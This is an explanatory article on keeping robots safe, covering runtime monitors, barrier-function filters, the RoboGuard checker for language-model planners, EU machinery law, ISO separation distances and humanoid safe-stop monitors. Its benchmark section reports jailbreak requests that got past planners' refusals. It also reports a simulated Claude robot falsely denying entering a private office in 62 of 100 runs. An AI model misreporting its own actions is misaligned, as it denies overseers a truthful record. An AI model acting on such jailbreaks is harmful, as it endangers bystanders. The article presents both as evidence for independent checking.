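A checker can be more or less separate from the planner, though. Two programs on one computer both stop when it crashes, so *S3A* (2012) describes a design that puts the safety controller and its switching logic on their own chip. A second AI model can evaluate actions separately, but if it uses the same camera as the planner, neither will detect a person hidden behind a rack. It helps to ask the supplier which single fault would disable both the planner and the checker.

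### Switching to a simpler controller

A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks a machine's actions as it runs and blocks or changes any that fall outside set limits. Blocking an action doesn't determine what the robot should do instead, which is a problem when it is already moving. The *Simplex* design addresses this by pairing the complex controller that normally drives the robot with a simple backup that engineers have verified. A decision module switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

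*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system within its limits from then on. This definition accounts for the machine's inertia. The decision module switches to the simple controller a little before the machine leaves the recoverable states, with a margin for how far the state can change between two checks.

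For the warehouse robot, the simple controller could brake in a straight line. If it brakes at 1 m/s², the robot stops from 1.2 m/s in 1.2² / (2 × 1) = 0.72 m. A decision module that checks ten times a second lets the robot travel another 0.12 m between checks, so the module must switch to the simple controller no later than 0.84 m from the mouth of a closed aisle. Until then, the complex controller can be a language model or a little-tested update, because the guarantee depends on the brakes, the sensors and the module.

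It is hard to find a simple controller that is safe in every situation where it might take over. Braking is easy to verify, but stopping can cause harm. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) found that robots interrupted in a task may carry on with it or do something else unsafe, such as dropping the bottle they are holding. If a robot is holding a tote in the air, the simple controller should stop the wheels and keep the gripper shut.

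Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the second controller's commands at runtime, so the controller does not have to be proven safe beforehand. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), systems of this type verify a whole sequence of commands before using it and switch to a stored safe sequence if the check runs out of time. In one of the case studies by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks provably avoided collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. Checking at runtime requires more computing while the machine is moving.

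### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A Simplex monitor changes nothing until it takes over completely. A *safety filter* intervenes earlier and more gently, by changing each command as little as necessary. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a quantity *h* that engineers calculate from the robot's state. It is positive where the robot may be, zero on the boundary and negative in the forbidden region. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

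dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. (The full theory, which *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out, is more general.) Far from the boundary, *h* is large and may fall quickly. On the boundary it may not fall at all.

Take a robot driving towards a closed aisle, and let *h* be the distance *d* to the aisle. If the robot approaches at speed *v*, the distance changes at the rate −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −αd, or

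v ≤ αd

With α at 1 per second, the robot may approach at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away and at 0.1 m/s when it is 0.1 m away. A robot that always drives at the limit is d₀e^(−αt) away after *t* seconds, a distance that shrinks but never reaches zero.

If the planner commands 1.2 m/s straight at the aisle from half a metre away, the filter passes on 0.5 m/s, the nearest command that satisfies the condition. The filter does not change a command to drive past the aisle at the same distance.

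The guarantee holds only under assumptions that a real robot can easily break.

**Braking.** To stay on the limit, the robot has to slow down at a rate of αv, which is 1.2 m/s² at its top speed. The brakes in the Simplex example can slow it at only 1 m/s², so it would exceed the limit immediately. The engineer has to lower α to about 0.83 per second. The robot then starts slowing 1.44 m from the aisle, twice its shortest stopping distance.

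Suppose the measured distance can be 10 cm too long and the command takes effect 0.2 seconds after the measurement. When the robot measures half a metre, the true distance may be only 0.4 m, and the robot covers some of that during the delay. The speed limit becomes v ≤ α(0.4 − 0.2v). With α at 1, this is about 0.33 m/s, a third less than the simple formula allows.

An aisle's boundary is fixed, but a boundary around a person moves with them. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s and α is 1, the condition at a distance of 1 m requires the robot to back away at 0.5 m/s. If there is a rack behind the robot, no permitted command satisfies the condition.

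**What the command controls.** *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the rate of change of *h* must depend directly on the command. Distance meets this requirement if the software sets the wheel speed. If the software sets acceleration instead, the engineer needs another *h*, such as the distance minus the braking distance.

A filter can also keep a robot safe but stop it from reaching its goal. When the goal lies directly behind the forbidden zone, the robot drives up to the edge and stays there, because every small movement towards the goal would break the condition. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these unwanted resting points, along with endless loops. Filters can also "chatter", or switch the command rapidly back and forth. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* gives this as one reason to prefer Simplex on machines with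 little computing power.

In the warehouse, a filter suits boundaries that the robots work beside all night, because it lets them keep moving. An emergency switch to braking suits boundaries they should rarely approach. The two can run together, as long as the filter acts first.

### Checking rules written in words

Neither method can distinguish a leaking tote from a dry one. A rule such as "do not harm anyone" or "don't carry anything that is leaking" must first be translated into a form that software can compare with a plan.

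*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker called RoboGuard that does this in two stages. Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard the rules in plain language and a list of the robot's functions, such as "go to". During the work, RoboGuard also receives the robot's current map, which lists places, the routes between them and the objects near each place. A language model works out what each rule means on this map, one rule at a time. If a rule requires the robot to keep away from people on the floor and the map shows someone kneeling in aisle 6, the result might be "never go to aisle 6". The model writes each result in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen.

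In the second stage, a conventional algorithm rather than a language model checks the proposed plan step by step against the formal statements. If the plan satisfies them, it goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with one that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that, with this division, the final plan will always satisfy the formal statements, whatever the planner proposed. The remaining uncertainty is whether those statements express what the designer meant, which the proof doesn't cover. In their tests, the planner and the checker used the same model, GPT-4o, but received different inputs. The checker never saw the user's request, so the user couldn't argue with the checker.

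Some robots have no readable plan to check. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands directly, usually in short batches. *Pre-VLA* (2026) presents a small network that evaluates each batch before the robot carries it out and has the model generate a new one if it looks dangerous. This catches bad movements, but the checker is a trained network, so its judgements don't come with the kind of proof a barrier function offers.

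Language-based checks are slow, which limits what they can do while a robot is moving. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, describes a slow loop that runs about once a second to reason about images and rules, alongside a fast geometric check on movement. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels more than a metre between slow checks. Zhu and colleagues found that a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, with ten or more checks in a task, and switched to models that return only a score or a choice. The practical design has the slow loop turn words into a geometric limit, such as a zone around the kneeling picker, which the fast loop then enforces.

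Blocking also enforces only prohibitions, not duties. Rule 4 requires the robot to message the supervisor about a tote on the floor, and if the robot drives past without sending a message, the monitor has no action to block. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that guards that only block struggle with household tasks in which the instruction is harmless but a hazard develops along the way. To enforce a duty, the monitor needs a timer. If the robot has recorded a fallen tote and sent no message within, say, ten seconds, the monitor can send one itself.

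### How well the checkers have done

The RoboGuard tests used seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of each and ran them in three types of simulated surroundings, for 210 runs per condition and more than 1,500 in all. When requests were designed to get past the planner's own refusals, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92.3% to 2.3%. The share was 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

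RoboGuard allowed all ten harmless tasks in both settings. That is encouraging, but a checker that wrongly blocked one harmless task in ten would still allow all ten about a third of the time. In a warehouse with hundreds of trips a night, wrongly blocking even 2% of them would make the staff want to turn the checker off.

The tests also show that the method depends heavily on its first stage. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the language model from reasoning step by step before writing its formal statements, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Some of the remaining failures involved objects with two uses, such as a hammer, which can be a tool or a weapon.

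Zhu and colleagues tested newer models and more ordinary dangers. Their 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks include carrying a cup past a laptop and putting a dumbbell into a laundry basket just as a cat jumps in. Without the gates, six leading models caused harm, or came close enough to count, in 9% to 77% of runs. The gates reduced the rate for every model, and to zero for four models on the physical robot. They report that the gates did not greatly reduce task completion. Thirteen physical tasks are too few to show that harm has become rare, but the comparison is useful because it tested current models on hazards that didn't depend on a malicious user.

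*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on household hazards. The best recognised more than 90% of unsafe single actions, but producing a long plan that was safe throughout proved much harder. This supports using a model to check actions one at a time, including its own, even where nobody would trust it to plan alone. Such checks may miss a hazard spread over several steps that are each harmless by themselves.

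AI models have often failed to follow rules about physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images paired with a rule. In the image test, a model reads a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and points to the objects it may handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when it concerned what their gripper could hold. These were the leading models of September 2025, and all have successors. Additional training on only 200 examples gave one Gemini model the lowest rate of rule-breaking in the comparison, so training can fix at least part of the problem.

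Google DeepMind's later robot models have improved on this. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model followed safety instructions and detected nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone was near and let it resume once the area was clear. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announces a companion benchmark that tests whether such a model refuses unsafe actions and requests human input when uncertain.

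Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also warns that the earlier models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### When the machine doesn't recognise what the rule is about

In RoboGuard, a rule about people has no effect until the robot has added a person to its map. In one demonstration, a user asked the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was initially empty, so RoboGuard produced no restriction and the robot began exploring. Once the robot had found someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard added a restriction against approaching them. If the mapping software had labelled the person as a coat stand, the formal check would have run correctly but failed to protect them. Ravichandran and colleagues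 list the need for an accurate map as the first limitation of their method.

Models also recognise danger less well through a camera than in text. In tests by Jindal and colleagues, the three leading models identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Every family of models was less accurate on video, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure isn't an estimate of everyday risk.

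In 62 of 100 runs in the same experiments, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. The record of which rules a robot broke should therefore come from the checker and the position log, not from the robot's own account.

The easiest remedy is to choose which mistake the robot will make. A permission should require positive recognition. Under rule 6, the robot may ask to push an object only if it has identified it as a trolley and as empty. A protective rule should apply by default, so the robot slows to 0.3 m/s near anything it can't identify as a rack, a wall or another known object, whether or not it looks like a person. As a result, it will sometimes slow down unnecessarily, for example near a stack of cardboard. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes the same drawback for conservative geometric limits, which block valid actions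 close to the boundary.

The manager can also replace a category that is hard to see with a quantity that is easy to measure. Fragile objects are difficult to recognise from a picture, but a cap on grip force protects both glass and cardboard. Batteries are hidden inside totes, but the stock system records which totes contain them, and a radio tag can transmit that information.

A second source of information helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose pickers kneel in the aisles forty times a night, the camera misses one kneeling person in fifty, and a picker forgets to close the aisle one time in fifty. With the camera alone, the robots would fail to detect someone on most nights. With both protections, if their failures are unrelated, both would fail for the same picker about once in two months. A second camera on the same mast would help much less, since the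 same low shelf would block its view. Even the panel and the camera can fail together, for example if one tripped fuse cuts power to the panels and the lights.

A light barrier or laser scanner at the entrance to the aisle only has to detect that something has interrupted a beam, which is much easier to get right and to prove correct than recognizing a person. If it also triggers the brakes without going through the planner, it protects people even when the software is wrong about everything else.

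## Fitting permissions to guards, stops and machinery law

A light barrier that brakes a robot without involving the planner performs a *safety function*. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, defines this as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Engineers build safety functions to a stated reliability, and the law limits who may alter them. The ordinary permissions on the manager's sheet have neither safeguard, so the manager has to work out which rules also need a safety function.

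### Why a permission is not a safety function

Rule 2 slows a robot to 0.3 m/s near people. That limit is a number in a settings file. A supervisor who is behind schedule and knows the password can change it to 0.8, a software update can reset it to the maker's default, or the file may fail to load after a restart. In each case the robot keeps driving with no warning light, and staff may not notice the problem until the robot injures a packer.

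Under the European Union's regulation, a machine's moving parts must stop, or be unable to start, if any component of a protective device is missing or fails. A light barrier typically achieves this by sending a steady signal while its beam is intact, so a broken wire stops the machine just as a person in the beam would. The touch panels in the warehouse aisles, by contrast, send a message only when a picker closes an aisle, so the robots can't distinguish a dead panel from an open aisle. The manager could have each panel report "open" every second and make the robots treat an aisle as closed when its reports stop.

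That change would make rule 5 much better, but it wouldn't make the panel a safety function, because nobody knows how often the panel wrongly reports "open". ISO 13849-1, an international standard, grades the reliability of safety functions from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A supplier can support such a figure for a certified laser scanner with tests and component data, but nobody can do so for a settings file that three people know how to edit.

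The law also restricts changes. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the operators nor the machine may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. So the manager can choose any speed below the manufacturer's cap but can't change the cap. If the site alters a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan for, and this creates a new hazard that requires extra guards or protective devices, the alteration may count as a "substantial modification", in which case the site takes on the manufacturer's duties.

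The regulation's list of safety components also includes software and components that use machine learning, and the latter need a stricter conformity assessment. But an AI planner doesn't become a safety component just by running inside a machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, explains that an AI system fulfils a safety function under that act if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, automation or efficiency don't count. A buyer should therefore check what purpose the supplier has declared for the software, because a planner may avoid people very well in a demonstration without anyone having promised that it will.

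The manager can find the rules that need backing by asking whether someone would be more likely to get hurt if a given rule stopped working and nobody noticed.

| Rule | If it fails unnoticed | What could back it up |
|---|---|---|
| 2: slow down near people | The robot hits someone at full speed | A laser scanner that limits the speed and stops the wheels |
| 3: pick nothing up from the floor | A damaged battery reaches the bench | A switch that disables the gripper below the lowest shelf |
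| 4: report fallen totes | The tote lies there for longer | The timer in the software monitor is probably enough |
| 5: stay out of closed aisles | The robot runs into a kneeling picker | A light barrier across the aisle |
| 6: push with at most 50 N | A trolley pins someone against a rack | A force limit in the wheel drives during a push |

Some of these are cheap. The gripper switch doesn't need to recognise a tote or a battery, only the height of the arm.

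### Stops, permissions and commands

When a stop, a permission and a task command disagree, the stop comes first, then the permission, then the command. For speed, the robot takes the lowest of three values:

speed = min(commanded speed, permitted speed, speed allowed by the safety functions)

Suppose the planner commands 1.2 m/s, rule 2 permits 0.3 m/s because a packer is near, and the scanner allows zero because it detects a leg 40 cm ahead. The robot stands still. For actions that have no speed, such as closing the gripper, the robot acts only if the planner commands the action and both the rules and the scanner permit it.

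A sensor triggers a *protective stop* automatically, whereas a person triggers an *emergency stop* by pressing a button. Under European Union rules, a stop control has priority over the start controls, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode and serve only as a backup to other safeguards. A robot with an emergency stop button still needs a light barrier, because a picker kneeling with their back to the robot won't press the button.

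A supervisor's approval doesn't change this order. Approving a trolley push under rule 6 lifts a prohibition, but the scanner keeps working. The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to perform its safety functions by itself even when someone orders an action remotely.

Duties are more awkward because a stop can prevent a robot from carrying them out. Rule 7 requires a robot to leave the main aisle when the fire alarm sounds, but people hurrying past will keep triggering its scanner, so it may stay in the escape route for the whole evacuation. The stop should still take priority, because overriding it would let the robot drive into a crowd. The manager can reduce the problem beforehand by moving the robots' waiting positions out of the main aisle.

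The order also matters when a stop ends. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard, so a robot can reasonably drive on once a packer has stepped out of its way. After an emergency stop, releasing the button must only make a restart possible, and someone then has to start the robot deliberately. Rule 9 doesn't distinguish between the two. Read literally, it requires the supervisor to go out to a robot every time someone walks in front of it, and people would soon ignore it. The manager should restrict Rule 9 to emergency stops and faults.

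A restart also shouldn't restore an old approval. If a robot stopped ten minutes ago halfway through pushing a trolley, somebody may now be standing behind the trolley, so the robot has to ask for approval again.

Maintenance needs its own arrangement because a technician may have to move a machine with a guard open. The regulation permits this if selecting the maintenance mode simultaneously disables all other modes, allows hazardous movement only while the technician keeps acting on a control, limits that movement to reduced-risk conditions, and prevents anyone from triggering hazardous movement through the machine's sensors. If it doesn't do all four, the mode must activate other protective measures. A maintenance tablet that can set any wheel speed with one tap wouldn't meet these requirements.

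### How far apart a person and a robot must be

Suppose the warehouse installs a robot arm on a fixed base at bench 2 to move goods from totes into cartons while packers work nearby. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, describes ways to protect the packers without a fence. In one of these, *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure the distance between the arm and the nearest person, and the arm slows or stops before the two get too close.

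The distance formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated that specification's requirements for shared workspaces. The revision also uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot", which is sensible because a robot arm that is harmless holding a sponge can be dangerous holding a knife.

The formula adds up everything that can shorten the gap before the arm has stopped:

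S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Z₁ + Z₂

Here vₕ is the person's speed and vᵣ is the arm's speed towards them. Tᵣ is the reaction time, from the moment the sensor could detect the person until the brakes begin to act, and Tₛ is the time the arm then needs to stop. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, designers use 1.6 m/s, the standard figure for a walking person. Suppose the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.3 s. The last three values in the table are illustrative allowances.

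| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) | How far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| vᵣTᵣ | How far the arm moves before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| B | The arm's braking distance, if it slows evenly | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach past the point of detection | 0.20 m |
| Z₁ | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
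| Z₂ | Possible error in the arm's position | 0.05 m |
| S | Required distance | 1.24 m |

The arm must therefore begin its protective stop while the person is still at least 1.24 m away. The person's walking accounts for just over half of this distance, so a slow sensor requires a lot more floor space. Each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.16 m for the person's movement and 0.10 m for the arm's.

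Two of the values may be too low. An arm with a heavy load may hold its speed for most of the stopping time, and in the worst case B doubles and the total becomes 1.39 m. The maker's stopping data for the heaviest load at full reach should give the right value for B. The allowance C depends on where the sensor is. A scanner at ankle height detects legs, while the person's hand may already be an arm's length ahead. With a more realistic 0.85 m for C, the required distance is 1.89 m, so moving the sensor can reduce the distance more than slowing the arm.

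A lower speed shortens the distance in several ways because the arm also stops sooner. At the same braking rate, halving the speed halves the stopping time. The last column of the next table gives the time the arm needs to carry an item 1.2 m, ignoring acceleration.

| Arm speed | Stopping time | Required distance | What a packer can do meanwhile | Carrying time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.24 m | Tape cartons across the bench, 1.5 m away | 1.2 s |
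| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.84 m | Fill the next carton, 1 m away | 2.4 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.66 m | Stick on labels, 0.7 m away | 4.8 s |

Slowing the arm from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s reduces the required separation by 40 cm. Halving the speed again reduces it by only 18 cm and adds twice as much time per item as the first reduction. Even an arm that barely moves needs about half a metre, because the person still walks 0.16 m during the reaction time and the allowances stay the same. No permitted speed lets a packer reach into the carton the arm is filling. For that job, the arm has to stand still under monitoring, or the designer has to use the standard's other method, which allows contact but limits its force and pressure. Deciding which shared jobs are worth the lost time is part of dividing the work.

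A lower speed counts in this calculation only if a safety function holds the arm to it. Suppose the manager sets the *permission* to 0.25 m/s, shrinks the scanner's stop zone to 0.66 m to match, and lets people work at 0.7 m. An update then restores 1.0 m/s. If someone steps towards the arm, the stop begins when they are 0.66 m apart, but the arm needs 0.89 m to stop in time, even without any allowances, so they collide. A designer who can't reliably enforce the lower speed has to calculate with the highest speed the arm can reach.

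Wheeled robots that carry goods come under a different standard, ISO 3691-4, but the same arithmetic is a useful check on rule 2. The warehouse robots travel at 1.2 m/s and brake at 1 m/s², so they take 1.2 s to stop. With the same reaction time and allowances, the distance is 2.08 + 0.12 + 0.72 + 0.35 = 3.27 m. Rule 2 starts slowing them at 3 m, which is 27 cm too close if someone is walking straight at the robot. At 0.3 m/s the robots need only 1.07 m. The manager should raise the 3 m to about 3.5 m and leave the protective stop to the scanner.

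### What European law lets a supervisor do

Formulas like this one assume that the machine protects people without help. The European Union's regulation makes the same assumption about "autonomous mobile machinery", which it defines as mobile machinery with a mode in which all the essential safety functions work without permanent interaction from an operator. Such a machine must run in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

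Section 3.2.4 of Annex III then deals with the supervisor. Where relevant, the machine must have a *supervisory function*, a remote link through which a person receives information and alerts and can give limited orders. The section sets these requirements:

- The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its working area.
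- It must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- These actions may be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
- If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

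The regulation describes this surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time and a packer can fill boxes between alerts. But a handset that shows only text messages would hardly give a complete view, and it wouldn't show the aisle before a remote start. The handset needs at least a live map and a camera image. Rule 9 is stricter than the law on this point because it requires the supervisor to stand within sight of the robot.

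Under the last requirement, all four robots have to stop if the link to the only handset counts as the supervisory function and the handset's battery runs out. A second charged handset on the wall is a cheap precaution against this. The stop must also be safe, since the regulation also requires that losing the power supply or the network connection not create a hazard or make a machine drop what it is holding.

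Read literally, the section lets the supervisor use the remote stop only if the protective devices are working, even though a failed device is one of the best reasons to stop a robot. The section probably relies on other requirements for that case, since the moving parts must stop automatically when a protective device fails and the emergency stop must always be available. A designer should ask the body that assesses the machine before making the remote stop depend on a working scanner.

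The regulation is also unclear about approvals. When the supervisor allows a robot to push a trolley under rule 6, the approval is not a stop, a start or a move to safety. It could plausibly be treated as an input to task planning, outside the supervisory function, with the robot pushing the trolley under its own safety functions, but the text doesn't settle this. An official guide to the regulation may help. According to IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine safety software, the European Commission plans to publish the guide in the fourth quarter of 2026 and has released drafts of some chapters.

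The regulation doesn't cover every machine in a mixed-initiative team. It excludes most household appliances for domestic use, which fall under rules on electrical equipment, and road vehicles that need type approval. Section 3.2.4 therefore requires a supervisory function for an autonomous loader in a quarry, but not for a robot vacuum cleaner or a driverless taxi.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Products that lawfully reached the market before then under the old Machinery Directive may stay on sale, so the new requirements matter mainly for the next robots the manager buys. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes a correction that moved the starting date from 14 to 20 January and a 2024 amendment that added emergency procedures for goods needed in a crisis. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 contains both, and neither affects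 the supervisor.

A further amendment in July 2026, after that consolidation, leaves section 3.2.4 and the starting date unchanged but changes where the requirements for AI come from. As EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a vision system that detects people could previously have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union has now told the Commission to add the technical requirements for such systems to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. Buyers of robots whose person detection relies on machine learning can expect new requirements during the robots' working life.

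### When stopping is dangerous

So far, stopping has been the safe response to every conflict. That works for an arm on a fixed base, and mostly for a robot on wheels, but a humanoid robot needs power to balance. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot collapses and may fall on the person who pressed the button.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens studied the problem with PRISM, a program that continually estimates whether a humanoid could stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the power cut with a fallback controller. When someone triggers a stop, it brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground and its arms beside its body. People can then attach a support harness, for example, and switch the robot off, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*.

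Even this manoeuvre can go wrong, for example if the robot is near people, standing on a slippery floor or holding an object. In the study, the fallback controller had no information about the robot's surroundings, so a descending arm could hit anything next to it.

Sun and colleagues call a state safely stoppable if the fallback is likely enough to succeed from there. For a state *x*, they define

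V(x) = the probability that the robot reaches the stable stance within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit on the way

The "safe-stoppable envelope" is the set of states in which V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. Nobody can calculate this envelope exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and finding its edge by trial would wreck the robot. So the researchers recorded the robot's states during a task, loaded them into a simulator, and triggered the stop there. They labelled each simulated stop safe or unsafe and trained a neural network to predict the label from the state.

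Most states are far from the edge of the envelope and are of little use for training the network. PRISM trains a first version of the network on three runs of the task. In each later round, it adds three new runs and samples densely in the stretches where the current version makes its largest errors, and sparsely elsewhere.

The test robot, a Unitree G1 a little over four feet tall, had to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. In simulation, the final network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states and 94.3% of the safe ones after 7,339 stops. An ordinary network recognised 78.3% of the unsafe states with a similar number of stops spread evenly over the task, and needed 12,564 stops to reach 89.2%.

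When the researchers sampled the task evenly, about 28% of the states were labelled unsafe, meaning that pressing the stop button at that moment would have ended in a collision or a fall. The unsafe states were concentrated in picking up and putting down, while ordinary walking was mostly safe. In the typical failure, the robot's legs stayed where they were and its upper body hit something during the stop. An observer would probably have guessed instead that a walking robot is harder to stop than one standing at a conveyor.

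Sun and colleagues tested the network on five new runs of the real robot. It recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but would have raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the safe ones. Each state was labelled safe or unsafe by simulating a stop from it, so the test shows that the network copes with real movements, but not that the real robot would have stopped as the simulator predicted. Friction is a particular worry, because recognition of unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when the simulated floor had more grip than in training. On such a floor the feet can't slip a little, so hard braking can tip the robot over the edges of its planted feet, a kind of failure that the network hadn't learned to predict.

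The researchers can trade missed dangers against false alarms by moving the threshold. At the most cautious setting they list, the network recognised 99.4% of the unsafe states and 62% of the safe ones. They go too far in arguing that a rate above 99% satisfies safety integrity level 2, a grade of reliability in industrial safety standards. Level 2 does require a rarely needed protective function to fail less than once in a hundred demands. But that limit covers failures in the sensors, computer and motors, as well as design mistakes, on the real machine, while the 99.4% describes one network on simulated states from one task. A function that works continuously must instead meet a limit on failures per hour, and the experiment didn't measure an hourly failure rate.

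Sun and colleagues propose that the monitor trigger the fallback when its confidence drops below the threshold. But if the robot is already outside the envelope, the fallback is the action most likely to fail. Either the monitor has to act while a stop would still succeed, or a separate recovery movement, which the researchers suggest as future work, must first bring the robot back inside. For now, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, the monitor warns a human operator.

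Designers can already use this finding to set permissions. If the robot can't stop well while reaching over the conveyor, a rule can allow that reach only while nobody is within three metres, and require the robot to pull its arms back before it waits for an answer. The rule keeps the dangerous states short and away from people. It requires only knowledge of where the stops failed in simulation, not a neural network.

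The law allows stops of this kind. The European Union's regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and allows it to trigger protective movements. After a normal stop, however, the machine must cut the energy to its actuators or, if there is an operational reason not to, monitor and maintain the standstill. Under established standards for emergency stops, the power likewise goes off immediately or once the machine is at rest. A humanoid that has to keep balancing does not fit these categories well. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found a lag between the technology and the use of key safety standards in research.

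More ordinary machines have the same problem on a smaller scale. An arm that loses power may sag under its load, a truck that brakes hard on a ramp may tip its cargo over, and a robot that stops in a fire door blocks it. The designer should write down, for every kind of stop, where the machine will come to rest, what it will be holding, and whether it needs power to stay there.

### When people need permission too

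If a machine is too heavy to stop in time, the site needs to control who may enter its area, as mines with driverless trucks do. A loaded haul truck in an open-pit mine can weigh several hundred tonnes. At 40 km/h, with an assumed braking rate of 2 m/s², it travels 31 m after the brakes take hold, so detecting someone on foot and then stopping is a poor main protection.

NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant Guideline*, from the Australian state of New South Wales, uses the term "autonomous operating zone", taken from the international standard ISO 17757, for a designated area in which machines are authorised to operate autonomously. WorkSafe Western Australia's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2025), addresses situations in which people also drive vehicles through the zone. It warns that combining autonomous and crewed operations can add risks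 beyond those of conventional mining. The code covers trucks, loaders, drills and dozers in surface mines, underground mines and quarries, and gives guidance on developing and evaluating safe work procedures. WorkSafe Western Australia notes that an inspector may refer to an approved code when ordering a mine to improve or stop its work.

In a typical entry procedure, the driver of a service vehicle stops at the boundary and calls the control room. The controller checks that the vehicle's position transmitter appears on the map and then gives permission to enter. Once the vehicle is inside, the control system keeps the trucks clear of it. Before the driver gets out to walk, the controller must close that part of the zone to the trucks, and reopens it only after the driver has reported leaving.

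Permission to enter doesn't keep people and trucks apart by itself. PACE Today, an Australian trade magazine, reports a collision between an autonomous truck and a crewed water cart, a vehicle that sprays mine roads. The truck was significantly damaged, and the cart's driver had minor injuries. The cart had a display for monitoring the autonomous trucks' paths, but the driver wasn't aware of what the truck was about to do. The investigators also blamed inadequate procedures for managing changes when staff planned and assigned roads in the control system. So an entry permission should name the roads it covers and lapse when somebody changes those roads. The driver then has to stop and ask again instead of relying on a display while driving.

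The warehouse has the opposite default. A picker may walk into any aisle and close it, and the robots lose their permission to enter. That is reasonable for a light robot that can stop within a metre. In the mine, the trucks keep their permission until a controller withdraws it, and the person waits outside. The choice of default should depend on the machine's stopping distance and how reliably it detects people, since whichever side waits has to know the rule.

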